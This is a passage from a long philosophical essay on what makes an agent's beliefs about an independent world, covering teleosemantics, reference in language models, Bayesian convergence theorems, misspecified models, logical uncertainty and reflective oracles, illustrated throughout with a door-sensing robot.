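The encyclopedia then offers a repaired version, adapted from Michael McKinsey. The first step is that in every possible situation where a person has roughly their present powers of reasoning, they understand that anyone with a body is not a brain in a vat, and therefore have the concept of a brain in a vat. But a lifelong brain in a vat can't have that concept, since it has had no contact with brains or vats. So the person is not a brain in a vat in any of these situations. A sceptic should object to the first step, because a brain in a vat might reason just as well as anyone else, but about virtual bodies and vats. On the causal theory, it would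 never have understood the sentence about real ones.

Lewis has a different complaint, that the argument clears the brain of only certain errors. If the brain thinks "I am in Vienna", it isn't wrong about the Austrian city, because its word "Vienna" refers to part of the program. But it might be making many other errors, and so still be badly deceived.

### How a state can be about something and get it wrong

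Using causes to explain what a belief is about raises a problem, because mistaken beliefs have causes too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The paper is the *target*, the thing the person is trying to represent, but the *content* of the person's mental state is "cat", so the state misrepresents the paper. A theory of aboutness has to explain why the content is "cat" even though paper caused the state.

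The simplest causal theory, on which a state is about whatever causes it, can't explain error. Suppose a person mistakes crumpled paper for a cat. If cats and crumpled paper both cause the same state, the theory implies that the state is about cats-or-crumpled-paper, so the person made no mistake. The same problem arises for a robot whose door sensor reads "open" one time in five when the door is shut. On this theory, "open" would be about either an open door or a shut one that produces that reading, so it could never be wrong.

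Informational theories appeal to reliable correlations instead of individual causes. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, and smoke carries information about fire. But Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, agree with critics that correlation alone isn't content. A correlation holds between types of event over many cases and doesn't make any single case correct or incorrect, so smoke that comes from something other than fire isn't false.

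Theories of overall fit do better because they look at all of an agent's states together. Their method is like sliding a half-transparent map over the land until it matches as well as possible. Each symbol is then about whatever lies under it, and the false beliefs are the features that still don't match. These theories allow for error as long as there isn't too much of it.

In *Teleosemantics!*, Abram Demski, who introduced Emmy with Garrabrant, argues against fit. One of his arguments concerns *mutual information*, which measures how much learning about one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The robot's sensor reading is about the door and not the other way round, but mutual information is symmetric, so each supplies the same amount of information about the other. If the robot starts with even odds and its sensor is right 80% of the time, that amount is about 0.28 bits, out of the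 1 bit needed to be certain.

Mutual information also doesn't distinguish correct readings from incorrect ones. If someone crosses the sensor's wires, so that it is right only 20% of the time, a reading still carries 0.28 bits. A defender of fit could decode "open" as "shut" and say the robot is usually right. But the robot would still drive into shut doors, because the rest of the machine operates as if "open" means open.

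Demski gives two more cases against the theory of overall fit. A blindfolded person who thinks they are in London when they are in Paris may have a detailed mental map of their surroundings that is entirely wrong. A defender of the theory can say that years of accurate beliefs tie the map to London, but Demski doubts that overall fit must always give that result. He also imagines someone who writes a love letter on a map because there is no other paper. Under the theory, the letter would have to match the land too, though it has nothing to do with it.

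The idea of function gives a way out of these difficulties. A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even when it is diseased and can't. Many philosophers explain this by the gland's history. Pineal glands exist today because earlier ones secreted melatonin, which helped their owners survive. If mental states can have functions in the same sense, they can also fail to perform them, and misrepresentation would be a kind of malfunction.

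Mann and Pain defend a version by the philosopher Ruth Millikan, which has a sender, a signal and a receiver. A honey bee that has found food dances, and other bees fly where the dance directs them. Evolution shaped the dancing and the following together. The followers' need to reach the food determines what the dance has to correspond to. The dance is false if there is no food where it directs them.

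In the door robot, the sensor circuit is the sender, the counter is the signal and the motor is the receiver. The motor drives forward when the counter is high, which works only if the door is open. So a high counter is about an open door rather than light or voltage, even though both come between the door and the counter in the causal chain.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that such signals track things and can fail, but deny that they represent the world as being a certain way, which could be true or false. They point out that selection can't distinguish between descriptions that always applied to the same things. A frog's ancestors survived by snapping at things that were at once flies, small dark moving things and food, and nothing in that history determines which of these the frog's visual state represents. Mann and Pain reply that truth and falsity require only a correspondence the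 signal is supposed to have, and that nobody has to specify the description under which the frog sees the fly. This reply works for the bee's dance. But a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if its state represents flies and no mistake if its state represents small dark things, so the choice of description still affects what counts as an error.

On *functional role* theories, a state's content depends on what produces it, which other states it leads to and what the agent then does. These theories explain why the crossed-wire robot is wrong. But a state's role also includes any tendency to mistake paper for cats, so defenders must specify which parts of the role determine content. If only relations between states inside the agent count, Putnam's shuffle applies again, since Maddy could draw all the same inferences as everyone else.

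The choice of theory matters in practice for a robot that engineers train in a simulated corridor and then move to a real one. On a causal theory, the robot's "door open" state is at first about a number in the simulating computer, because only that number has caused it. On a theory of function, the state can be about real doors from the start if the engineers kept it because it would work in real buildings.

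### Demski's teleosemantics and its miraculous counterexample

*Teleosemantic* theories explain meaning by function. Philosophers usually ground functions in natural selection, but Demski includes any kind of optimization. In his version, a symbol is about whatever some process has optimized it to reflect accurately.

The theory explains why maps are about land and not the reverse. Mapmakers could improve the match between a map and a coastline by redrawing the map or by digging up the coast, and they redraw the map. The theory also applies to one symbol at a time, so the love letter is not a problem for it. Nor does it need an outside reader to give the map its meaning. Such a reader would already need meaningful thoughts, and explaining those would require another reader.

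Demski admits that optimizing for fit may be a complicated idea, and a thermostat shows one complication. A heating system adjusts a room's temperature until it matches the thermostat's setting. The temperature has therefore been optimized to fit the setting, as the definition requires, but it isn't about the setting. Requiring Millikan's receiver would help, since nothing uses the room's temperature to find out the setting.

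Lies are another difficulty. Someone who lies that "the sun is green today" hasn't chosen the words for their accuracy, yet they mean that the sun is green. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski answers that a whole society keeps words tied to things by correcting misuse and discouraging lies. If he calls a hose a "wire", people can truly say both that he means a hose and that "wire" doesn't mean hose, because he and the society are both optimizing the word, and the society's optimization is more powerful.

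The best-known objection to teleosemantics comes from Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment. By chance, particles in a swamp form an exact copy of a living man. Swampman walks home and talks about his friends. He has no evolutionary or personal history, so if meaning depends on history, his thoughts aren't about anything.

Demski said that Swampman's thoughts are meaningful because they are best understood as optimized to match the world, just as a grandmaster's moves are best understood as attempts to win. James Diacoumis objected that no process had optimized Swampman's thoughts. He argued that if describing them as optimized is merely useful, their content no longer comes from their history, and Demski has abandoned teleosemantics.

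Demski responded by distinguishing two senses of "optimized". A thing is *historically optimized* if some process optimized it, and *structurally optimized* if treating it as optimized predicts its features well, whatever its origin. Swampman is structurally but not historically optimized.

Whether meaning depends on structure or on history, some consequences are hard to accept. In all the gas in the universe, some particles must at some moment spell out "1+1=2". If structure is enough, this accidental arrangement means that one plus one is two. The hypothesis that the gas contains an intended message predicts gas badly in general, but that doesn't solve the problem, because it predicts this patch of gas at this moment very well. If history is required, the gas means nothing, but the first thoughts of Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person formed by chance, also mean nothing.

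Demski thinks the second drawback is acceptable. He cites the philosopher David Papineau, who compares teleosemantics with the claim that water is H₂O. Being able to imagine a different chemical that behaves just like water is no evidence about what water is. Demski adds that Swampman's brain would soon begin adjusting his thoughts to his surroundings, and those thoughts would then have a history. Someone who recognizes only evolution as an optimizer can't give this answer. Demski treats the matter as a choice between definitions and thinks his discussion is too loose to support firm conclusions.

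Diacoumis thinks we can accept that Swampman has thoughts without accepting that a gas contains messages. When a fly passes a frog, the frog's visual system produces a state, and the system that controls its tongue consumes that state. Diacoumis proposes that a state has content because it plays this role between a producer and a consumer, even if no process ever selected the arrangement. On this view, Swampman has thoughts because he has a complete set of producers and consumers. The gas has no such systems, so if somebody reads a message in it, the content is in the reader.

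He acknowledges that several consumers may use one state, in which case the theory must specify which of them fixes its content. Error is another problem. When an ordinary frog snaps at a pellet, its history can explain why this is a mistake. If a frog formed by accident a minute ago, its visual system would respond to flies and pellets alike, and its tongue would snap at both. Nothing in its present structure shows that it was meant to catch only flies. A commenter on Demski's essay notes that it has proved difficult, though perhaps not impossible, to explain, without appealing to history, what a thing is supposed to do.

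Swampman, a duplicate of a person that forms by chance and so has no history, matters less for artificial agents than for the philosophy of mind, because people build working robots deliberately. A copy of a trained network also has a history, since engineers made the copy because the original worked.

### Whether a language model's words refer

When a language model writes "Paris is in France", the sentence can inform a reader about Paris even if the model means nothing by it, just as a printed atlas can. The dispute over what the model's words are about is therefore separate from the dispute over what its internal states are about, and only the second directly concerns whether an agent's beliefs can be about a world that exists independently of its models.

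The traditional sceptic is John Searle, who in 1980 imagined himself in a room answering Chinese messages by following a rule book. People outside would think the room understood Chinese, but Searle would be shuffling symbols that meant nothing to him. He concluded that following formal rules isn't enough for meaning. He thought giving the room a camera and a robot's body wouldn't help, because the camera would only supply more symbols.

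Putnam's shuffle supports part of this. Suppose every name and predicate in a model's training text referred to something else, in the systematic way that Maddy's do. The text would be identical, and training would produce the same network. So the patterns within the text can't by themselves determine what its words refer to. If the words refer, they do so because of how the text or the network is connected to the world, or because Lewis is right about natural referents.

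In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that the history of a model's training text may be enough for the model's words to refer, even if the model has never had a camera or a body. Most people who mention the mathematician Peano have never met him, and some of what they believe about him is false. They still refer to him because they got the name from others in a chain of speakers that leads back to him. A model's training text also comes from such speakers.

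The argument undermines the simple objection that a model has never seen Paris. It leaves open whether a model takes over a name as a speaker does or merely copies it as a photocopier does. On many versions of the causal theory, a speaker has to intend to use a name for whatever others used it for, and sceptics can deny that a model intends anything. Demski's account of lies offers some help, since the society that keeps the word "Paris" tied to the city also corrects a chatbot that misuses it. But this explains why the public word refers to Paris, even when it is printed in an atlas, and so doesn't show that the model has beliefs about the city.

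Inherited reference can't explain names that nobody has used before. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from the view that models are like libraries, which pass on content that people created. On this view, even new sentences could get their meaning from old words, but a new name for a new thing is harder to explain. Suppose an agent exploring a building finds an unmarked door, gives it a name that no human author has used for it, "Door Q", and later reports that Door Q is locked.

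Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model might have intentions of its own, as a librarian does. They appeal to *interpretationism*, on which a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Such attitudes wouldn't require consciousness. A defender of the library view can reply that "Door Q" gets its reference from the user who reads the report. This reply is less convincing if the agent stores the name and uses it to find its way back before any person has seen the name.

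Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how a network's internal states, which are lists of numbers, could be about anything beyond other numbers. Their answer is close to teleosemantics. After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further on people's ratings of its answers. If raters prefer accurate answers, this training strengthens the internal states that help the model get the world right, and those states acquire the function of tracking it. Mollo and Millière argue that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of aboutness. Images are just more data, and a network could learn to predict them without any of its states having the function of representing what the images show.

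This answers Searle on one point, since his rule book arrived finished and nothing corrected it when an answer was false. But the argument depends on what training rewarded. Raters reward answers they believe are accurate, and also answers that flatter them. On the same theory, a state that training strengthened because it pleased raters would be about what raters like. Predicting text raises the frog's problem again, since a state that helps predict the word "barks" after "the dog" might be about dogs or only about how people write about dogs. Experiments that find a match between a network's states and the world can't decide this alone, because the world and what people write about it went together throughout training.

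Demski raises the related worry that, on a teleosemantic theory, an agent's words would seem to mean nothing if it chose every statement for its consequences and never for accuracy. He doesn't accept this conclusion, because an agent with goals other than accuracy may still need to make particular statements accurate in order to cooperate.

Hutto and Myin are sceptical for a different reason. They hold that only social practices can produce states that are true or false. On that view, the door robot's counter merely tracks the door, however well it works. A language model is a harder case for them because it learned from the products of social practices and people now correct it in conversation. The sceptics dispute whether that makes it a participant in those practices.

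Teleosemantics gives a clearer answer for an agent that acts on what it stores. If developers train an agent to open doors and keep the versions that succeed, the state that guides the agent's hand has a producer, a consumer and a history of success with doors. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues advise asking what a learned state is a state of, and in this case the question can have a definite answer. The same network may contain other states that training shaped only to predict words, and those could be about text even while the agent is opening a door.

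## What is proved about agents described from outside

Mathematicians who study ideal learners settle by definition what a belief is about, so they don't have to explain what makes it about one thing rather than another. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) sets out the usual framework. A true environment, written μ, assigns a probability to every possible series of observations. The learner doesn't know μ, but it has a list of hypotheses that also assign probabilities to every series. Each hypothesis starts with a positive weight, which is the learner's initial degree of belief in it.

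To predict the next observation, the learner averages the hypotheses' probabilities according to their weights. This average is the *mixture*. Bayes's rule then raises the weight of any hypothesis that predicted the observation better than the mixture did, and lowers the weight of any that predicted it worse.

The door robot's sensor is right 80% of the time. The robot starts with equal weights on two hypotheses, that the door is open and that it is shut, so the mixture gives the first reading a 50% chance of being "open". If that reading is "open", the weight on the door being open rises to 80%, and the chance that the next reading is also "open" rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

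Both of the realist's claims hold in this framework. The environment μ is independent of the learner, because the mathematician fixes it at the start and no change in the learner's weights can alter it. Hypotheses are the same kind of mathematical object as environments, so a hypothesis is true if it is identical to μ. Putnam's question about what connects the word "cat" to cats does not arise here, because a hypothesis identical to μ needs nothing further to connect it to μ.

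### The cost of not knowing the true environment

Theorists often score forecasts by *log loss*. A forecaster who gave probability *p* to what happened loses log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is 0 bits for a certainty, 1 bit for a 50% chance and 2 bits for a 25% chance. The probability of a series is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the losses at each step add up to log₂(1/*P*), where *P* is the probability the forecaster gave to the whole series.

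Suppose a hypothesis *h* has initial weight *w*. The mixture's probability for a series *x*, written ξ(*x*), is a sum with one term for each hypothesis. One of those terms is *w* × *h*(*x*), and none is negative, so

ξ(*x*) ≥ *w* × *h*(*x*).

Taking the logarithm of 1 over each side gives

log₂(1/ξ(*x*)) ≤ log₂(1/*h*(*x*)) + log₂(1/*w*).

The left side is the mixture's total loss, and the first term on the right is the total loss of *h*. The mixture therefore loses at most log₂(1/*w*) bits more than *h*, however long the series is. If the true environment has a weight of 1/1024, the learner loses at most 10 bits more than it would if it knew the environment from the start.

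The door robot gave each hypothesis a weight of 1/2, so it can fall at most 1 bit behind the true hypothesis. If the door is open and the first two readings are both "open", the true hypothesis gave them a probability of 0.64 and the mixture gave them 0.34. The robot is then 0.91 bits behind and can fall at most 0.09 bits further.

If the true environment involves no chance, the hypothesis that describes it has zero loss, so the mixture's total loss over an unlimited future is at most 10 bits. The mixture loses at least 1 bit each time it gives what happens next a probability of 50% or less, so this can happen at most ten times. For environments that do involve chance, Hutter shows that the mixture's probabilities for the next observation almost surely converge to the true ones.

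μ does not appear in the inequality, which holds for every hypothesis on the list and every series of observations, wherever they come from. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) therefore distinguishes reliability from optimality. A predictor is *reliable* if its predictions converge to the truth whenever the true environment is on the list. It is *optimal* if it does nearly as well as every forecaster on the list, whether or not any of them is right. Only reliability requires a true environment, so instrumentalists can accept everything about optimality by treating the hypotheses as rival forecasters.

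### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The largest list of hypotheses in common use goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed considering every hypothesis that a computer could calculate. In Hutter's version, a hypothesis has weight 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. If a program of 1,000 bits can compute the true environment, then by the bound, not knowing that environment adds at most 1,000 bits to the agent's total prediction loss.

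Another way to define nearly the same prior is to feed a universal computer random coin flips as its program. The prior probability of a series is then the chance that the computer's output begins with that series.

Solomonoff's predictor is reliable if the true environment is computable. Hutter thinks this is a mild assumption, because a physical system that no computer could simulate would overturn a widely held thesis about computation. Sterkenburg regards it as a real restriction and cites the statistician Mark Schervish's joke that nature isn't known to share statisticians' computational limits. Claiming only that the predictor is optimal seems to avoid the problem, since then only the forecasters it is compared with have to be computable.

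But Putnam had already found a difficulty with this in 1963. For any computable predictor of ones and zeros, we can build a series by always choosing a next digit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 50%. A computer can follow this rule, so a universal predictor should learn the series, but this predictor's log loss is at least 1 bit at every step. Therefore, no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. A mixture that does learn them all is not computable, and is at best an ideal that real forecasters can approximate.

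The weights also depend on which universal computer defines the programs. Switching computers changes the length of every shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large. Hutter accepts that this can make predictions from short series arbitrary, but replies that people have a long series, namely all their scientific knowledge so far.

AIXI, the ideal agent that Demski and Garrabrant use as their example of a dualistic agent, adds actions to this picture, so each hypothesis gives the probabilities of observations and rewards for every course of action. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments using the prior weights. AIXI can still do badly in a particular environment.

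*Embedded World-Models*, part of Demski and Garrabrant's series for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that this result is nearly the definition of AIXI. A more informative theorem covers a variant that sometimes picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current weight, and acts as if it were true. In the long run, this variant does as well as possible in any environment that a computer with a source of randomness could simulate. Both results assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. The log-loss bound can't replace that assumption, because an agent that perfectly predicts the results of the actions it takes may never learn what a better action would have done.

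The mathematics of AIXI also makes an assumption that the independence claim does not, which is that nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite the agent's policy. For this reason, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

### When learners come to agree

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that learners who start with different beliefs often end up making the same forecasts. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and testing opinions*, state the theorem for two probability distributions, P and Q. If every event with zero probability under P also has zero probability under Q, then their forecasts become arbitrarily close as both are updated on the same data, with probability 1 according to Q. This applies to forecasts of the whole future, not only of the next observation.

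The condition is close to necessary. Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads 60% of the time and another is certain of 40%. Each gives zero probability to the long-run frequency that the other is sure of, so no number of tosses will bring their predictions closer. If each had given the other's hypothesis a probability of one in a million, the theorem would apply.

Pomatto and colleagues describe two interpretations of the theorem. It is about agreement if Q is a second learner's opinion, and it shows that P's forecasts become accurate if Q is the process that produces the data. A mixture meets the theorem's condition if it gives the true environment any positive weight, because any event with probability zero under the mixture then also has probability zero in the true environment.

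Agreement of this kind is weak evidence for a common world. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that the theorem, under its Bayesian interpretation, concerns only beliefs. The learner with opinion Q should be certain that the two learners will agree, but could be wrong about what data will arrive. The theorem also assumes that both learners see the same observations, which is much of what a common world was supposed to explain.

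### Models that no data can separate

The robot can forecast every reading accurately and still be ignorant of things it doesn't observe. Suppose a shut door is either latched or locked, and the robot's sensor can't distinguish the two. Just before each push, a mechanism latches or locks the shut door at random, with equal probability and independently of earlier pushes. The robot considers two models that differ only in what happens when it pushes.

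| | Push opens a latched door | Push opens a locked door | Push opens a shut door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| Model B | 60% | 20% | 40% |

The robot can't tell from what it has seen how the mechanism has set the lock this time, so in both models its next push has a 40% chance of opening a shut door. Any given series of readings has the same probability in both models, however often the robot pushes. But the models differ on whether anyone can ever push open a locked door.

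Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, prove that such pairs are common. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model with hidden states, observations and actions, like the ones Levine describes.) If two hidden states produce the same observations, then under fairly mild conditions there is another model with different hidden dynamics that gives the same probabilities for every series of actions and observations, so even unlimited data would not help anyone choose between the two models. They construct the second model by blending the two hidden states slightly and adjusting the dynamics to cancel the effect on every observation.

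According to Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, a Bayesian learner's odds between two models never change if the models always assign the same probabilities to the observations. A robot that starts with even odds between models A and B will still have even odds after a million pushes, although it forecasts its readings as well as someone who knew which model was true.

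Sometimes an agent's own policy keeps it from telling two models apart. Murjani and Patel give the example of a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after each late delivery on it. The planner can never learn from the records whether lateness lasts into the next period, because no shipment goes out then. A single shipment in that period would test this. An agent cannot tell whether its odds between two models are moving slowly or will never move, but Murjani and Patel give an algorithm that takes two models and, for most policies, determines whether the data can separate them. If the models differ only in situations the policy avoids, exploring further can reveal an experiment that would separate them. No course of action would help the robot with the lock, but a sensor that could detect the bolt would.

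Zhang and colleagues also give conditions under which data do reveal the hidden dynamics. One condition is that each hidden state has its own distribution of readings. Even then, the learner recovers the states only up to relabelling. It may discover two kinds of shut door, one of which opens more easily, without knowing which kind people call "locked". This is a small version of Putnam's shuffle. Zhang and colleagues suggest matching states to labels through known signatures, such as a distinctive sensor pattern. Their suggestion resembles the reply to Putnam that causal connections determine reference.

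Hutter defines an environment as an assignment of probabilities to observations, so models A and B are the same environment, and the framework's "true environment" includes no fact about the lock. Someone who counts the two models as separate programs can give the shorter one more weight, but that preference comes entirely from the prior, and no observation will correct it.

### When the truth is not on the list

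Reliability depends on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner's only hypotheses are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of "60%" by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The logarithm of the odds therefore follows a symmetric random walk, moving up or down by the same amount with equal probability on each toss.

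The lead of heads over tails returns to zero infinitely often, but it also grows arbitrarily large in both directions. A lead of 12 heads is enough to make the learner more than 99% sure of "60%", and a lead of 12 tails makes it equally sure of "40%". The learner therefore keeps switching between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other, and never settles. It also spends little time undecided, since after 10,000 tosses there is about a 91% chance that it is more than 99% sure of one of its two false hypotheses.

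*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) uses the same example with hypotheses of 20% and 80%. The door robot has the same two hypotheses, and its loose sensor, which reads "open" half the time at random, corresponds to the fair coin. The robot will usually be almost certain whether the door is open, even though its sensor readings no longer depend on the door.

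The log-loss bound still holds, so the coin learner's total loss is never more than 1 bit above that of the better of its two hypotheses. But both hypotheses are wrong, so in the long run the learner loses about 0.03 bits more per toss than someone who knows the coin is fair, and the total difference grows without limit.

Beliefs do settle if one hypothesis is closer to the truth than the others. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that the learner's belief concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth, as *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains. This divergence is the average extra log loss per observation from predicting with the hypothesis instead of the truth. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, the learner will eventually become certain of "60%". That belief is stable and about the coin, but it is false.

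In an example from *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), the learner's predictions converge to the true probabilities even though it never stops abandoning its current models for more complex ones.

MIRI lists five things that can go wrong without realizability, and the coin illustrates two of them. The learner's beliefs can oscillate forever, and its probabilities may be miscalibrated, so events it calls 60% likely may happen only half the time.

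Estimates of averages can also be arbitrarily bad. A hypothesis that leaves out a one-in-a-million event loses very little accuracy on a typical day, but if the event pays a trillion dollars, the hypothesis is badly wrong about average income. Estimates of latent variables, the unobserved quantities in a model, can be bad too. If glare makes the door robot's sensor read "open" 60% of the time when the door is shut, the robot will become certain that the door is open, because 60% is closer to the 80% it expects from an open door than to the 20% it expects from a shut one. Finally, the learner may misidentify causes. If none of its hypotheses allows for a common cause, it may conclude that a falling barometer brings rain.

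For an agent inside the world it predicts, realizability can even be inconsistent, because the world may react to the agent's predictions.

### What the theorems establish about the two claims

The convergence theorems help the aboutness claim by showing that a learner can correct itself using only its own observations, even though the robot in the corridor can't compare its belief with the door. If there is a true environment and it is on the learner's list of hypotheses, the learner's forecasts will approach the true probabilities, and a mathematician can bound in advance how much error it will make while learning. But these results cover only what the robot will observe, not the state of the lock. They also don't apply to Demski and Garrabrant's agent Emmy, who is part of the world she models, because every hypothesis on her list is false. The log-loss bound guarantees only that she will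 predict about as well as the best of them.

The theorems can't support the independence claim, because those that mention a true environment assume that it exists. Murjani and Patel's result suggests that more data wouldn't support the claim either. Suppose a realist's hypothesis is that a door produces the robot's readings, and an instrumentalist's is that the readings follow the same pattern without anything producing them. Both hypotheses give every series of readings the same probability, so no reading will change the odds between them. A realist who thinks successful prediction is evidence of an independent world has to argue that an unexplained pattern was less plausible before any readings came in.

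## Limits on an agent that is part of the world it models

The ideal learners of the previous section stand outside their environments, so they can be as large as they need to be, and their forecasts don't affect what they forecast. An agent inside the world it models has neither advantage. It also can't work out everything that follows from its own beliefs.

Suppose the door robot has *m* bits of memory and the only other thing in its world is the door, which is either open or shut. Describing the whole world takes *m* + 1 bits, so a complete copy doesn't fit in the robot's memory. Adding memory doesn't help, because the new memory is also part of the world.

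The argument rules out an agent containing a complete list of the world's state, but not a short description from which that list follows. Programs can contain their own source code, and an agent might know the true laws of physics and the initial state of the universe. MIRI accepts that such an agent could be smaller than the world and still have the right model of it. But the agent couldn't calculate most of what the model implies, such as whether a particular door will be open on Tuesday.

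### Beliefs with unknown consequences

Suppose a computer will open the door if the trillion-trillionth decimal digit of π is even. The robot knows this rule and what π is. In standard Bayesian theory, it therefore knows whether the door will open, because anyone certain of some beliefs must also be certain of everything that follows from them. A real robot that can't calculate the digit would sensibly give the door a 50% chance of opening. This is *logical uncertainty*, uncertainty about the consequences of what one already believes.

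Logical uncertainty also makes it harder to learn from evidence. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the computer follows the π rule or tosses a coin, and then sees the door open. If the digit is even, this had a probability of 1 under the π rule and 1/2 under the coin toss, so the odds in favour of the rule should double. If the digit is odd, the rule is false. The robot can't tell which update to make.

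MIRI points out that an agent can't solve this problem by treating mathematics like any other subject, starting with probabilities for mathematical statements and updating them on whatever people prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable set of probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. A prior that a computer can calculate therefore contains no correct hypothesis, and beliefs based on it can swing back and forth, like those of the coin learner in the last section.

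Bayesians often defend their rules by showing that a person who follows them will never accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. Someone who has calculated the digit of π could sell the robot such a bet. *Logical induction*, a theory by Garrabrant and colleagues, protects an agent only against bets that someone could work out quickly.

The digit is even or odd regardless of what the robot believes. The robot can therefore be wrong about the door even if its theory of the door is entirely true, so misrepresentation doesn't require a false model.

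### An announcement that makes itself false

MIRI imagines someone drawing a map of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. The mapmaker can't draw an accurate map, even though the finished road will have a definite route.

The door robot can face the same problem. Suppose it announces a probability *p* that the door will be open, and a person who sees the announcement shuts the door if *p* is above 1/2 and opens it otherwise. The announcement is accurate if *p* equals the chance that the door will be open, given that the robot has announced *p*. That chance is 0 if *p* is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. It never equals *p*, so no announcement is accurate.

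Now suppose the person tosses a fair coin to decide when *p* is exactly 1/2. The chance that the door will be open is then also 1/2, so the announcement is accurate. Other ways of responding give other results.

| What the person does | Accurate announcements |
|---|---|
| Shuts the door if *p* is above 1/2, otherwise opens it | None |
| Does the same, but tosses a fair coin at exactly 1/2 | 1/2 |
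| Opens the door with probability 1 − *p*² | About 0.618 |
| Opens the door if *p* is above 1/2, otherwise shuts it | 0 and 1 |

The first person switches from opening the door to keeping it shut as *p* passes 1/2, so no announcement can match the result. If the chance of opening the door changes smoothly with *p*, as in the third row, at least one announcement is accurate. A real person who sometimes misreads numbers close to 1/2 would also respond smoothly, so the paradox requires someone who distinguishes such numbers very precisely.

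A robot that keeps learning from such an opponent loses at least 1 bit each day, as computable predictors do on the series Putnam built to defeat them. Suppose one of the robot's hypotheses, with a weight of 1/1024, is that the door is a fair coin. That hypothesis loses exactly 1 bit a day, and by the log-loss bound the robot can lose at most 10 bits more than the hypothesis in total. Each time the robot announces 60% or more, or 40% or less, it loses at least 0.32 bits more than the hypothesis does, so it can make at most 31 such announcements.

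The robot's announcements therefore get closer and closer to 50%, even though anyone who hears the announcement and knows the opponent's rule can predict with certainty whether the door will be open. The robot itself could announce 90% and privately expect the door to be shut, unless the opponent can read its memory.

### Two kinds of dependence

MIRI says of such cases that "different maps create different worlds". The state of the door depends causally on what the robot believes, because the robot displays a number and the person reads it and then moves the door. If the person leaves, the number no longer makes any difference. The independence claim has to allow this kind of dependence, as it allows a robot to open a door by pushing it, so MIRI's phrase contradicts the claim only if taken literally.

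The claim implies that the world is not simply whatever an agent believes it to be. The contrary person is an extreme example, since every announcement is wrong. Even the cooperative person in the last row of the table doesn't make every announcement accurate. If the robot announces 80%, the person will certainly open the door, so the robot should have announced 100%.

In one small exception, a belief and the fact it is about are the same thing. Suppose a cell in the robot's memory holds 1 or 0, and the robot uses a 1 there to mean "this cell holds a 1" and a 0 to mean "this cell holds a 0". Whatever the cell holds is true because the cell holds it. The robot's beliefs about doors, and even other agents' beliefs about the cell, are still separate from the facts and can be wrong.

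Self-reference is therefore little problem for the claim that the world exists independently of an agent's models, provided the claim allows those models to have effects in the world. It is a bigger problem for the hope that an agent could have a complete and true model of its world. If an opponent reacts to the agent's forecasts, there may be no forecast the agent could make without making it false. An observer whom the opponent ignores could still forecast correctly.

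### Reflective oracles

Tossing a coin at exactly 1/2 solved the problem for one person and one door. *Reflective oracles*, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, solve it for every computer program at once.

An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer, such as whether a given program will ever stop. Usually an oracle can answer questions only about programs weaker than those that consult it, so questions about the programs that consult it require a stronger oracle, and so on without end. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult that same oracle. Each question is whether the probability that a program will output 1 is above some threshold. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above the threshold and no if it is below. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

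Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program is more than 50% likely to output 1, then outputs 1 if the answer is no and 0 if it is yes. If the oracle answers yes with probability *a*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *a*. If *a* were below 1/2, this probability would be above 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time, which would make *a* equal to 1. If *a* were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time, which would make *a* equal to 0. The only consistent value is *a* = 1/2, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1/2.

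In the door example, the repair depended on the person agreeing to toss a coin, but here the oracle tosses it. A program can estimate any probability to any precision by asking the oracle about one threshold after another, but it can never confirm that a probability is exactly 1/2. It therefore can't treat 1/2 differently from values very close to it, which the contrary person had to do. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed-point theorem to prove that there is an oracle whose answers about all programs are consistent.

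### Players who predict each other

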